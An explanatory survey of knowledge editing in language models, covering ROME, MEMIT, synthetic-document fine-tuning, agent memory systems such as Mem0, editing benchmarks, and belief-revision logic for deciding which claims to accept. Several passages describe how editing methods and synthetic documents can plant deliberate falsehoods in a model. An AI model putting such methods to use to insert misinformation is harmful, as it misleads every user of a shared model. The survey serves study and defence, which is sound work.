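# Deciding which claims to accept when editing a language model's knowledge

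## What an edit request is and how it can go wrong

Knowledge editing means changing what a language model answers about a particular fact after its training has finished, without retraining it from the start. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before. It learns to do this through training on a large body of writing, which adjusts a very large set of numbers called its weights, and it picks up many facts in the process. For example, a model given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" will continue with "Seattle", although no line in its weights states that fact. Saying that a model holds a fact means little more than that it gives a certain answer when the question comes up. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) contrasts such a model with a knowledge base, an explicit store of facts that a person can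 open and read. A model's facts are spread over many weights, so nobody can simply look one up and delete it.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, if Okafor directs the Harbour Museum, an invented institution, the triple is (Harbour Museum, director, Okafor). A model holds this triple if it answers "Okafor" when asked who directs the museum. An edit request is a claim, such as (Harbour Museum, director, Lindqvist), that someone submits to a system so that its later answers agree with the claim. The model's prior knowledge is what it would have answered before the edit.

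Some of a model's knowledge was never right. De Cao and his co-authors used a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and edited it to answer "Windhoek". Other knowledge becomes outdated because the world changes after the training text ends. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" as an example of a common fact that large models recall. It stayed true for almost four more years, until John Ternus took over on 1 September 2026 (ABC News, *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook*, 2026). Facts can also change much faster. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November 2026, less than two weeks after he had resigned (ABC News, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as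 CEO*, name Colette Kress as the interim chief executive. An edit replacing Huang with Kress would have been correct when she took over but wrong less than two weeks later.

### Ways of adding a fact

The bluntest method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on text that states the new fact. Fine-tuning on a single sentence tends to change more than the intended fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on one made-up statement at a time. The model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one in every case, but it also got nearly 90% of questions about similar subjects wrong. In a more recent technique, a language model writes many documents that take the new fact for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and commentary, and the model being edited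 is trained on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact for the models in its main results. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated such documents in many subject areas as highly machine-generated, but training on them still changed its beliefs. A model's ability to recognise doubtful text is therefore no protection unless a separate step acts on that judgement, because training moves the weights towards whatever text it receives.

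A more targeted approach finds the weights that produce a fact and rewrites those. *Locating and Editing* ran a model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. It then ran the model again with noise added to the subject's name, which spoiled the answer, and restored one internal state at a time to find which ones brought back "Seattle". Across 1,000 statements in the model GPT-2 XL, the decisive states were in feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token (word or part of a word) of the subject's name. The paper treats the weight matrix W of such a layer as a lookup table, in which a vector k representing the subject retrieves a vector v representing what the model associates with it. Its method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), computes the key k\* for the subject, searches for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new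 object, and replaces W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Here C summarises the keys already in use, and Λ is set so that Ŵk\* = v\* while the other entries change as little as possible. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory*, spreads the change over several layers and solves for many facts together. In one test it put 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, and the model returned 96.7% of them. Both methods work in one direction only, so an edit to "the director of the Harbour Museum is Lindqvist" does not cover "Lindqvist is the director of", which needs a separate edit.

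An external memory supplies new facts when a question arrives, without changing the model's weights. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes one such system, LightEdit, which stores each new fact a user provides as a sentence. When a question comes in, LightEdit retrieves the closest stored facts, uses a small classifier to discard irrelevant ones, and puts the rest in the prompt. The model may still favour its old answer, so LightEdit also corrects the score of the answer's first token using log p′ = ℓ_new − αℓ_prior. Here ℓ_new is the token's log-probability given the stored facts, ℓ_prior is the log-probability the model gives to the old answer from its training, and α controls the penalty on the old answer. The classifier checks only for relevance, and no other step checks whether a stored sentence is true.

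In practice, edit requests arrive one after another, and methods that rewrite a model's weights handle this badly. Jung and her co-authors compared methods on successive edits drawn from zsRE, a standard set of factual questions. ROME produced the requested answer about 4% of the time and MEMIT never did, compared with 28% for the unedited model and 95% for LightEdit. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) also found success rates close to zero for ROME, MEMIT and two related methods. It calls the assumption that facts are stored in particular places in the network unverified, and argues for supplying facts in the prompt instead. In the experiments of *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, however, models given facts in the prompt gave them up more readily when a user pushed back than models that had learned them by training on thousands of documents. This is arguably an advantage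 when a claim may turn out to be false.

### What the standard scores measure

Papers on model editing often report four scores. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defined them in a way that later work largely follows, and added portability to the older three. In the table, f is the model before the edit, f\* is the model after it, and o\* is the requested answer. Each score is the share of test questions on which its condition holds.

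| Score | Condition | Example, with Lindqvist as o\* |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | f\*(q) = o\* for the edited question q | "Who is the director of the Harbour Museum?" yields "Lindqvist" |
| Generality (or generalization) | f\*(q′) = o\* for a rewording q′ | "Who runs the Harbour Museum?" yields "Lindqvist" |
| Locality (or specificity) | f\*(u) = f(u) for an unrelated question u | The answer about another museum's director stays as it was |
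| Portability | f\* gives the answer that follows from the new fact | "Which museum does Lindqvist direct?" yields "the Harbour Museum" |

Portability is the hardest of the four. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model's answer about where he lived as a student should also change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. Yao and colleagues found that SERAC, an external-memory method with reliability and locality of 90% or more on GPT-J, scored below 20% on every kind of portability question. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT got just over half of the one-step inferences right.

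None of these scores depends on whether the new fact is true. Reliability and generality compare the model's answer with the answer requested. Portability compares it with what would follow if the request were correct. Locality compares it with the model's own earlier answers, including any errors. CounterFact, the most widely used test set, was built by the ROME team and contains 21,919 records whose new facts are deliberately false, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The team used false facts because a model might already have partly learned a true one, so a correct answer after the edit wouldn't show that the edit had worked. A model with a perfect score on CounterFact therefore repeats the requested falsehoods consistently and in any wording. The score measures how well a method makes edits, but it doesn't help anyone decide which edits to make.

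The scores may also be a poor measure of how well a method writes a claim into the model. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) points out that earlier evaluations often used the same prompt for the edit and for the test, and reports average success of only 38.5% when the edited models had to answer realistic questions. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, and the models then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tried failed in this way on all four data sets. After an edit with "is not English", the models also tended to answer that the language was English. If this carries over to other facts, an operator who responds to a rumour by editing in "Lindqvist is not the director" could add the rumour to the model.

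### Bad requests, and what a system can do with them

Requests go wrong for different reasons. An honest mistake comes from a sender who believes the claim, such as a visitor who has confused the Harbour Museum with the Harbour Gallery. Noise is an error that doesn't come from anyone's belief, as when a program that gathers facts from web pages shortens "Lindqvist, director of exhibitions" to "Lindqvist, director". Toxic content is abuse presented as fact, such as a slur about Okafor, and a system may have reason to refuse the wording even when there is an accurate claim behind it. A planted lie comes from a sender who knows the claim is false and wants the model to repeat it. The ROME and MEMIT papers both warn of this use, and *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers used editing methods to insert misinformation and offensive falsehoods.

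Requests can also contradict one another. For example, one user might report that Lindqvist is the director, while another names Moreau. The formal definition of an edit request in *Mass-Editing Memory* assumes that no two requests (sᵢ, rᵢ, oᵢ) in a list have the same subject and relation but different objects. Meng and colleagues also removed such conflicts from CounterFact before they ran their tests. This simplification is sensible for testing how many facts a model can absorb, but a service that takes requests from the public cannot rely on it, because its users submit requests independently.

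A contradiction with the model's prior knowledge is weak evidence of a bad request. A request that names Lindqvist as director contradicts a model's knowledge that Okafor holds the post, but so would any true report of a new director.

A system's acceptance rule determines how it handles edit requests, and it has four possible outcomes. The system can accept the request and answer "Lindqvist" from then on. In a shared model, where one set of weights or one store of facts serves many users, everyone who asks will then get that answer. It can reject the request and keep "Okafor", which will be wrong if the appointment is real. It can postpone the decision until more evidence arrives, though its answer may be out of date in the meantime. A system that waited two weeks before acting on Huang's resignation would have given the wrong name throughout the gap, and then been right again without making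 any edit. Or it can store the claim with a label, for example that a user reported it on a certain date and nobody has confirmed it. The editing method limits which outcomes are possible. A memory that stores sentences can include a label, but ROME and MEMIT take a subject, a relation and an object, with no place for a date or a sender.

Suppose a model stores (Harbour Museum, director, Okafor) and three people, on separate occasions, report that Lindqvist is now director. In the first case, the museum appointed Lindqvist last week. In the second, the sender is thinking of the Harbour Gallery, and Okafor is still in charge of the museum. In the third, the sender is lying. The three requests are worded identically, and a successful edit would score the same on reliability, generality, locality and portability in each case. An acceptance rule that uses only the sentence and the model's prior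 knowledge must treat the requests alike, so it either accepts both false reports or rejects the true one. Because these cases are invented, they don't show how often each kind occurs or whether accepting or rejecting is the better policy. Postponing the decision or labelling the claim keeps the question open, but this helps only if other evidence later becomes available, such as a second report, an official record or the sender's history.

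Some people think the newest claim should win because a later report usually reflects a later state of the world, so they would write in "Lindqvist" at once. Others think the model should resist claims that contradict what it has already learned, and would keep "Okafor" until there is strong evidence against it. A third approach is to check the request against a trusted knowledge base that people can inspect and correct. A fourth is to judge the request by its source, so that a notice from the museum's board counts for far more than an anonymous message. A fifth is to keep users' claims separate from the shared model and in a form the system can undo, so that a false report about Lindqvist reaches few people and does not last.

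## The view that the newest claim should win

On this view, a system should carry out each edit request, whatever it answered before. If one request names Lindqvist as director of the Harbour Museum and a later one names Moreau, the system answers "Moreau".

The argument for this view is that people write edit requests after the model's training text ended, so they may know of events the text could not contain. People also tend to send requests when there is something to fix. Staff at the museum have no reason to submit "Okafor" if the model already answers "Okafor", so honest corrections will nearly always contradict the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 out of 100 such requests are right. Accepting them all leaves five wrong answers, while refusing them all leaves 95. If the two kinds of mistake do equal harm, accepting every request is better than refusing every request as long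 as more than half are right.

Holders of this view also assume that whoever makes the edit has the right to make it. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT change a model's weights, which normally only its operator can do. An operator who disliked the model's answers could retrain or replace it anyway, so there is little point in having the model reject the edit.

Another worry is that a system able to reject corrections will keep its worst mistakes. AI researchers call a system corrigible if people can change its behaviour even when it has an incentive to stay as it is. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that a corrigible language model would accept any edit to its beliefs. If everyone trusted a particular belief, they would want the model to adopt it even if it clashed badly with the model's existing beliefs. A model that rejects whatever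 looks implausible will resist correction most where it is most confidently wrong, and chatbots have already told users that true news was false.

### How editing research builds the view in

Editing research mostly assumes that the newest claim should win. A method that rejected a false request would score lower on reliability, and one that rejected all the false requests in CounterFact would score close to zero. ROME's condition Ŵk\* = v\* reflects the same assumption, because it gives the method no way to refuse the new object. Hase and colleagues observe that earlier benchmarks treat edit requests as certain.

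*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result of an edit in logical terms. In slightly simplified notation, the edited model should hold K′ = B((K ∖ D) ∪ E), where K is the set of statements the model held before, E is the edit, D is the part of K that conflicts with E or its consequences, and B adds everything that follows logically. This definition never removes E, so the edited model always holds the new fact.

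### The success postulate

Logicians worked on a version of this problem long before language models existed. In the theory of belief revision, an agent's beliefs form a set K of sentences, and the question is how K should change when the agent receives a new sentence p. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes three basic operations. Expansion adds p and removes nothing, contraction removes beliefs, and revision adds p while removing enough old beliefs to keep the set consistent. Contracting K to remove "not p" and then expanding it with p produces a revision.

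The standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). It consists of postulates, which are conditions that a rational revision should meet. The table gives the six basic postulates in their usual modern form; two more deal with revising by several sentences at once. K∗p is the belief set after revising by p, and Cn(X) is everything that follows logically from X. In the examples, p is "Lindqvist is the director".

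| Postulate | Condition | For the Harbour Museum |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The system believes whatever follows from its beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | It believes that Lindqvist is the director |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ Cn(K ∪ {p}) | It adds nothing beyond what p and its old beliefs imply |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then Cn(K ∪ {p}) ⊆ K∗p | If its old beliefs didn't rule Lindqvist out, it gives none of them up |
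| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is | It doesn't end up contradicting itself |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K∗p = K∗q | The wording of the report makes no difference |

The success postulate expresses the newest-claim view. It puts no condition on p's source or on how many old beliefs p contradicts, so the agent must accept p whether it comes from the museum's board or from a prankster. When sentences arrive one after another, the postulate applies to each in turn, so the latest always overrides any earlier one that conflicts with it. This is less reckless if one reads AGM as describing what an agent should do after it has decided, in some earlier step, to accept p. Later theories drop the postulate and let the agent reject p.

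The postulates don't determine which old beliefs to give up. Suppose the system believes that Okafor is the director and that the museum has only one director. After accepting that Lindqvist is director, it could give up its belief about Okafor, or keep that belief and conclude that the museum now has two directors. Either result can satisfy all six postulates. Choosing between them requires a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up, and Almeida and Casals note that AGM offers little guidance on where to get one.

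Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon further distinguished revising beliefs from updating them in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It* (1991). An agent revises its beliefs when it learns more about a world that has stayed the same, and updates them when the world has changed. Suppose a system knows that exactly one of Okafor and Moreau sits on a museum's board, but not which, and then receives the sentence "Moreau sits on the board". If this is a discovery about the existing board, Okafor is not on it, but if the museum has just appointed Moreau, Okafor may or may not be on it. Updating changes each situation the agent thought possible just enough to make the new sentence true, so a board with only Okafor becomes a board with both, while a board with only Moreau stays the same.

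The difference also matters for the directorship. If Lindqvist took over last week, the system should still answer that Okafor was the director last year. If Lindqvist had held the post all along and the training text was wrong, the answer about last year should change as well, even though the triple in the request is the same in both cases.

The argument from age works well for updates but much less well for revisions. A later statement about something that never changes, such as the year the museum opened, is not more likely to be true just because it is later. Even so, Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for updating, like those for revision, require the new sentence to hold afterwards, so neither theory gives grounds for refusing a request.

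### Last write wins in agent memory

AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many sessions, often keep an external memory of what their users tell them. The simplest way to handle contradictions in that memory is to keep the value that arrived most recently for each subject and relation, a rule that comes from databases, where engineers call it last-write-wins.

Mem0, a commercial memory system, originally did something close to this. As Chhikara, Khant and colleagues describe in *Mem0* (2025), a language model extracts candidate facts from each new exchange, and the system retrieves the ten most similar memories for each fact. The model then picks one of four operations:

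- ADD stores a fact that is new to the memory.
- UPDATE replaces a memory with a more informative version of it.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the memory alone, because the fact is already there or is irrelevant.

"Lindqvist is the director" should therefore lead the system to delete "Okafor is the director". The procedure never compares how likely the two statements are to be true. In AGM's terms, DELETE is a contraction and ADD is an expansion. The published pseudocode performs only the contraction here, so a working system needs another step to store the statement about Lindqvist. The prompt used for answering questions also includes an instruction to prefer the most recent memory if contradictory ones remain. *Uni-Mem* (2026), a newer memory manager, still overwrites a stored record when an explicit correction arrives.

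Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, included contradictory facts in their benchmark, MemoryAgentBench. Each system receives a numbered list in which a false rewrite of a fact comes after the true original, and is told that higher numbers are newer and that it should use the newest fact. On a list of about 262,000 tokens, Mem0 correctly answered 18% of the questions about a single fact and 2% of those that required chaining several facts together. GPT-5-mini, which had the text directly in its prompt, did best, scoring 78% on the single-fact questions and 28% on the others.

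The rule is easy to follow, so these scores mostly reflect how badly the systems carried it out. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program that uses no language model. It parses the numbered statements, keeps the last one for each subject and relation, and looks up the answer. Across all the list lengths, it answered 80.25% of the 800 questions correctly, compared with 75.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) cites a study by Reddy and Challaram in which accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points when a fixed rule of taking the highest number replaced a language model's judgement.

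The benchmark also has faults. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 67 questions whose official answer depended on a fact that a later one had overwritten. One list gives New Delhi as the capital of India and later gives Grosseto, but the official answer to a question that depends on this is New Delhi. *CMI-Mem* (2026) also notes that because the later facts are fabricated, the model that writes the answers may detect a conflict and fall back on its prior knowledge. The benchmark normally counts this as a memory failure, although most users would be glad to have a system that didn't accept Grosseto as the capital of India.

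The latest mention of something in a conversation does not always describe its current state. Someone might say that Okafor is a museum's director and that Lindqvist will stand in until the end of April. In June, Lindqvist is still the last name mentioned, but Okafor is back in charge. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 234 simulated conversations designed to defeat simple policies, including trusting the most recent mention. The memory system Mem0 gave the current answer 15% of the time with one language model and 18% with another. The team's own system, which records which facts replace or depend on others, reached 36% with the better of the two models.

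*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on the histories of 12 simulated users. Some later statements in these histories were true updates, such as a change of job, and others were false, such as a wrong birthplace from a user who had earlier given the right one. The systems answered between 12% and 50% of questions correctly after true updates, and between 19% and 44% after false contradictions. LangMem did best on the updates and tied for worst on the contradictions, as one would expect from a system that favours new information. However, the true birthplace always came first, so a system that always accepted the oldest claim would do well on the contradictions without being any better at finding the truth. Most of the language models tested are small or more than a year old, and stronger current ones may score higher.

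Overwriting may also erase the right answer if the newer claim turns out to be wrong. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) compared deleting facts labelled as outdated with keeping everything, and found that deleting a current fact by mistake did more damage than keeping an outdated one. Deletion raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points across three models when the labels were perfect, but lowered it by about 18 points when about half of the labels were scrambled.

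Mem0's developers have since given up overwriting. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that updates and deletions sometimes destroyed information that mattered later, so the new version only adds information. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay in memory. According to Mem0's documentation, search results then rank the most relevant and current fact first. The newest claim therefore still tends to win. In the company's own tests, the knowledge-update score on the LongMemEval benchmark rose from 79.5 to 93.6. Contradictions remain hard to resolve. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, the new version scored 35.7 for resolving them at one million tokens and 32.5 at ten million.

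### What a request leaves out

Even a request that everyone agrees is correct may not settle what else the model should believe. If Lindqvist is now the director, Okafor may have retired, moved to another museum or died, and Lindqvist may or may not still run exhibitions. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact doesn't favour any of these. What follows from a request also depends on what the model already believes, which editing tests rarely check. Requests usually come without a source, supporting evidence or surrounding conversation. Hase and colleagues therefore regard the editing problem as underspecified. They also argue that it matters whether a model should accept every update or resist false ones from people it has no reason to trust, and standard tests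 don't specify which.

To measure how far edited models fall short, they built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right response. They took people and properties from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and made some properties depend on others, so that where someone studied affects their likely occupation. From this they generated 204 million tokens of text and trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, from scratch. They also fitted an ideal Bayesian agent to the same text. For a subject s and relation r, this agent gives an object o the probability

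p(o | s, r) = (1 + nₒ) / Σⱼ(1 + nⱼ),

where nₒ is the number of times the text has named o and the sum runs over all possible objects. For dependent properties such as occupation, the agent averages over the possible values of the property they depend on, weighted by their probabilities.

A Bayesian agent treats an edit request as some number of extra observations. Suppose there are ten possible directors and the text names Okafor 20 times. Counting one report of Lindqvist as a single observation gives Lindqvist a probability of 2/31, or about 6%. Raising this to 95% would require counting the report as 550 observations. A Bayesian agent therefore has no success postulate, and adopts a new claim only if the evidence for it is strong enough. In the experiment, each request counted either as 1,000 observations or as the smallest number that made the agent at least 95% confident. The experiment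 therefore examined what should follow from a well-supported request, and left open how much support a real request deserves.

The team made 5,000 test edits with a light form of fine-tuning that earlier work had found competitive with ROME. Afterwards, the model agreed with the Bayesian agent on 100% of the edited facts, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But on dependent questions whose answers the edit should have changed, agreement fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it. For example, one edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which led the Bayesian agent to switch its best guess about her occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model didn't make that inference. The team tested one editing method on a very small model and expect that a larger one might do better, so the 1% doesn't show how today's large models would perform. Still,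 a system that accepts every request and scores perfectly on reliability can end up with inconsistent beliefs.

Fuller requests would help with this. Liu, Yu and their co-authors replaced bare triples with short descriptions of events, because a description helps to show which old facts still hold. For example, "Okafor retired on Friday, and the board promoted Lindqvist from head of exhibitions" shows that the change is recent, that Okafor has left and that the exhibitions post is probably vacant. In their tests, a Llama 2 model was generally more certain of its answers to related questions when its prompt contained such descriptions than when it contained only the bare fact. However, a detailed description can also be deliberately false.

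Supporters of the newest-claim rule can reply that credibility should be judged before a claim reaches the model. A database carries out any change that comes from an account with permission, and its operator manages permissions through logins, reviews and signatures. An operator could edit a language model the same way, after checking that the request comes from the museum's staff account. Hase and colleagues themselves suggest that language models may be more like databases than agents, in which case the people who maintain a model are responsible for keeping it consistent.

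This is a good reply for a model that only its operator edits, although an authorised employee can still confuse the Harbour Museum with the Harbour Gallery, and in a shared model the mistake would reach every user. The reply is much weaker for memories that anyone can write to by talking to the system. A login can show which user sent a message, and that user is usually the best authority on where they live, but not on who directs the Harbour Museum.

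## The view that the model should resist what contradicts it

On this view, a system should keep its prior knowledge when an edit request contradicts it, unless the request passes some further test. A model that answers "Okafor" has probably learned the name from many documents, whereas a request to change the answer to "Lindqvist" may be based on one person's claim. Supporters also argue that training a model on contradictions can damage what it knows about unrelated subjects, even when the requested change is correct.

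### Theories that allow an agent to refuse

Some theories of belief change drop the success postulate, which requires an agent to accept any new information it receives. Logicians call belief change without this postulate non-prioritised, and *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) explains it as revision in which new information gets no special priority for being new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes success as the most controversial of AGM's six basic postulates. The postulate requires an agent to accept even a self-contradictory sentence, and because everything follows from a contradiction, the agent would then believe every sentence. An agent might also reasonably find some consistent claims too implausible ever to accept.

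In semi-revision, an agent accepts a sentence that contradicts some of its beliefs only if the sentence has more "epistemic value" than they do. The agent adds the sentence to its list of beliefs, then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some older ones. For example, a system would briefly hold that Okafor is the director, that Lindqvist is the director and that the museum has only one director, and would then drop whichever of the three it valued least. This procedure needs an explicit list of beliefs because in AGM's logically closed sets, the brief contradiction would imply every sentence, and the agent could no longer tell what it had believed before.

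David Makinson, one of AGM's three founders, proposed screened revision in 1997. The agent has a set of core beliefs that no revision may remove, and it accepts a new sentence only if the sentence is consistent with them. Suppose the system's only core belief about the Harbour Museum is that it has exactly one director. The claim that Lindqvist is the director is consistent with this, so the system accepts it and must give up its belief that Okafor is the director. AGM's basic postulates also allowed it to conclude that the museum has two directors. If "Okafor is the director" is a core belief as well, the system rejects Lindqvist and every later successor until someone edits the core, so a belief about who holds a post is a poor choice of core belief when the holder changes every few years.

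Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, put the idea in a more general form. They assume a set C of credible sentences and define a new operation ∘ from an ordinary AGM revision ∗:

K∘p = K∗p if p is in C, and K∘p = K otherwise.

A weaker condition called relative success replaces the success postulate: the agent either ends up believing p or changes nothing. Hansson and his co-authors also list plausible conditions on C. Whatever follows from a credible sentence should be credible too. If "Lindqvist or Moreau is the director" is credible, then "Lindqvist is the director" or "Moreau is the director" should be credible on its own. No self-contradictory sentence should be credible, although C may contain both a sentence and its negation, since an agent can be open to persuasion either way. They prove that for any C meeting these conditions, there is a set of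 core beliefs such that a sentence is credible exactly when the core doesn't imply its negation. An operator who lists credible claims therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, which beliefs no accepted claim may contradict.

Logicians are still developing this approach. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) study an agent that ignores any sentence that would destabilise its beliefs.

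A system that ignores claims outside C cannot take account of how many people make the same claim. If three people separately report that Lindqvist is the director and the claim is outside C, the system's beliefs after the third report are the same as before the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible remedy called improvement, in which a report makes a sentence more plausible without yet making the agent believe it, so that later reports are more likely to be accepted. A system using this method would also need a way to check that the reports were independent, because one person could send the same message three times.

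### Doubting a claim or accepting part of it

Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023) distinguish two levels of credibility in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*. The agent adopts highly credible claims and ignores incredible ones. If a claim p is credible enough to raise doubt but not to be believed, the agent keeps only the beliefs in its original set K that it would still hold after accepting p, which gives the new belief set (K∗p) ∩ K.

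Suppose the system puts the report about Lindqvist in this middle grade. It then keeps only the beliefs that it held before the report and would still hold if it accepted the report. Before the report it believed that Okafor was the director, and if it accepted the report it would believe that Lindqvist was, so it keeps neither belief. It does keep "Okafor or Lindqvist is the director", because that follows from either one. A user who asks who runs the museum would learn that it is one of these two people. This is a sensible response to an uncertain report, but it also lets anyone with a halfway plausible lie stop the system from giving the correct answer.

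An agent can also accept part of a claim. In selective revision, it replaces p with a weaker sentence f(p) that follows from p, and revises by that. Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, extend this to updating, where the world itself has changed. Their example is a robot with instructions to move a cup to a table and fill it, when the cup may be broken and a broken cup can't hold anything. They compare four rules:

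| Rule | What the agent concludes if the cup was broken |
|---|---|
| Standard updating | The cup is on the table, broken and full, which is impossible |
| Credibility-limited updating | Nothing, because the agent discards the possibility that the cup was broken |
| Consistent credibility-limited updating | The cup is still on the floor, broken and empty |
| Selective credibility-limited updating | The cup is on the table, broken and empty |

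The selective rule works through each situation w that the agent thinks possible. In symbols, the situations it considers possible after the update are

[K ◇ p] = ⋃ min([f_w(p)] ∩ C_w, ≤_w), for all w in [K].

[K] is the set of situations compatible with the agent's beliefs, and C_w is the set of situations that could credibly follow from w. The function f_w gives the part of p that the agent accepts if it starts from w, [f_w(p)] is the set of situations where that part is true, and min selects the most plausible of them under the ranking ≤_w. If all of p could credibly happen from w, f_w must leave p unchanged.

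Suppose the museum's system receives the request "Okafor has retired and Lindqvist has taken over", and its stored knowledge suggests that Lindqvist may have died last year. If Lindqvist is alive, the system accepts the whole report. If Lindqvist is dead, it could accept only that Okafor has retired. Partial acceptance suits the robot better, since a cup that can't hold water can still be moved to a table. In the museum's case, a sender who names a dead person as director may well be wrong about Okafor too.

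All of these theories leave the user to decide how credible a claim is, and describe what to do with it afterward. Almeida and Casals also note that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast as the set of beliefs grows. A language model doesn't contain a list of sentences to revise, so an engineer who wanted it to resist contradictions would first need a way to detect them.

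### Detecting contradictions from inside the model

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, built such a detector for GPT-2, an early language model. It sorts each statement into one of three classes. A familiar statement matches what the model already holds, a novel one concerns something it knows nothing about, and a dissonant one contradicts it. The familiar and dissonant statements came from CounterFact. For the novel ones, the team had a newer GPT model rewrite real facts about imaginary people and places, so that "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" became "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". The detector works as follows:

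1. It runs the statement through the model and records the activations, which are the numbers that the model's internal units produce.
2. It computes the gradients, which measure how strongly training on the statement would push on each of those units, and in which direction. It doesn't carry out the training, so the model stays as it was.
3. For each layer, it summarises the activations and gradients by their mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles. In some versions it first scales them by how active each unit was during earlier training.
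4. It passes these summaries to a simple classifier, which has learned from labelled examples what each class tends to look like.

A statement that the model has learned thoroughly should produce gradients close to zero, because training on it would have almost nothing to correct. The best classifier sorted 99.5% of statements correctly when GPT-2 had recently been fine-tuned on the familiar facts. Accuracy was 94.7% with the pretrained model, where the familiar facts were ones GPT-2 had learned in its original training. Using activations or gradients alone gave about 91% on the pretrained model.

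The detector can also work from the model's output alone. A further test used only the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens near the end of each statement, and accuracy on the pretrained model rose to 98.3%. An engineer could therefore build a similar detector for any model whose next-token probabilities are available.

The test was probably easier than real use would be. Some of the invented facts contained strange names, such as "Floating Academia of Zephyria" and "Cloud Realms", which a classifier might use to recognise them. More importantly, CounterFact's contradictions are all false. The classifier was never tested on a true report of a change, so its accuracy doesn't show that it can tell such a report from a false one.

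### Damage to unrelated knowledge

Clemente and colleagues want to detect contradictions mainly because training on them made a model forget unrelated facts. They first trained the smallest GPT-2 on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new facts that didn't contradict anything. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model still got about 93% of the old facts right. They then trained it on 1,000 statements that contradicted the newer facts but were unrelated to the old ones, and accuracy on the old facts fell to 18.2%.

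The team tried to prevent this by training only some of the network's units, or neurons, and freezing the rest. They called neurons "plastic" if earlier training had involved them least, "stubborn" if it had involved them most, and "candidate" if they had the largest gradients for the new statements. When the new facts contradicted nothing, training only plastic neurons kept accuracy on the old facts above 98%. But when the team trained 20,000 plastic neurons on 1,000 contradictory statements, the model learned nearly all of the statements and kept only 7.7% of the old facts.

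They also repeated the experiment with 10 and 100 contradictions and included the editing methods ROME and MEMIT. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of old, unrelated facts the model still answered correctly, followed by the percentage of contradictory statements it learned.

| Method | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.7 / 100 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
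| 8,000 candidate neurons | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |
| ROME | 89.1 / 24.0 | 43.1 / 30.0 | 15.2 / 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 / 0 | 97.6 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 19.8 |

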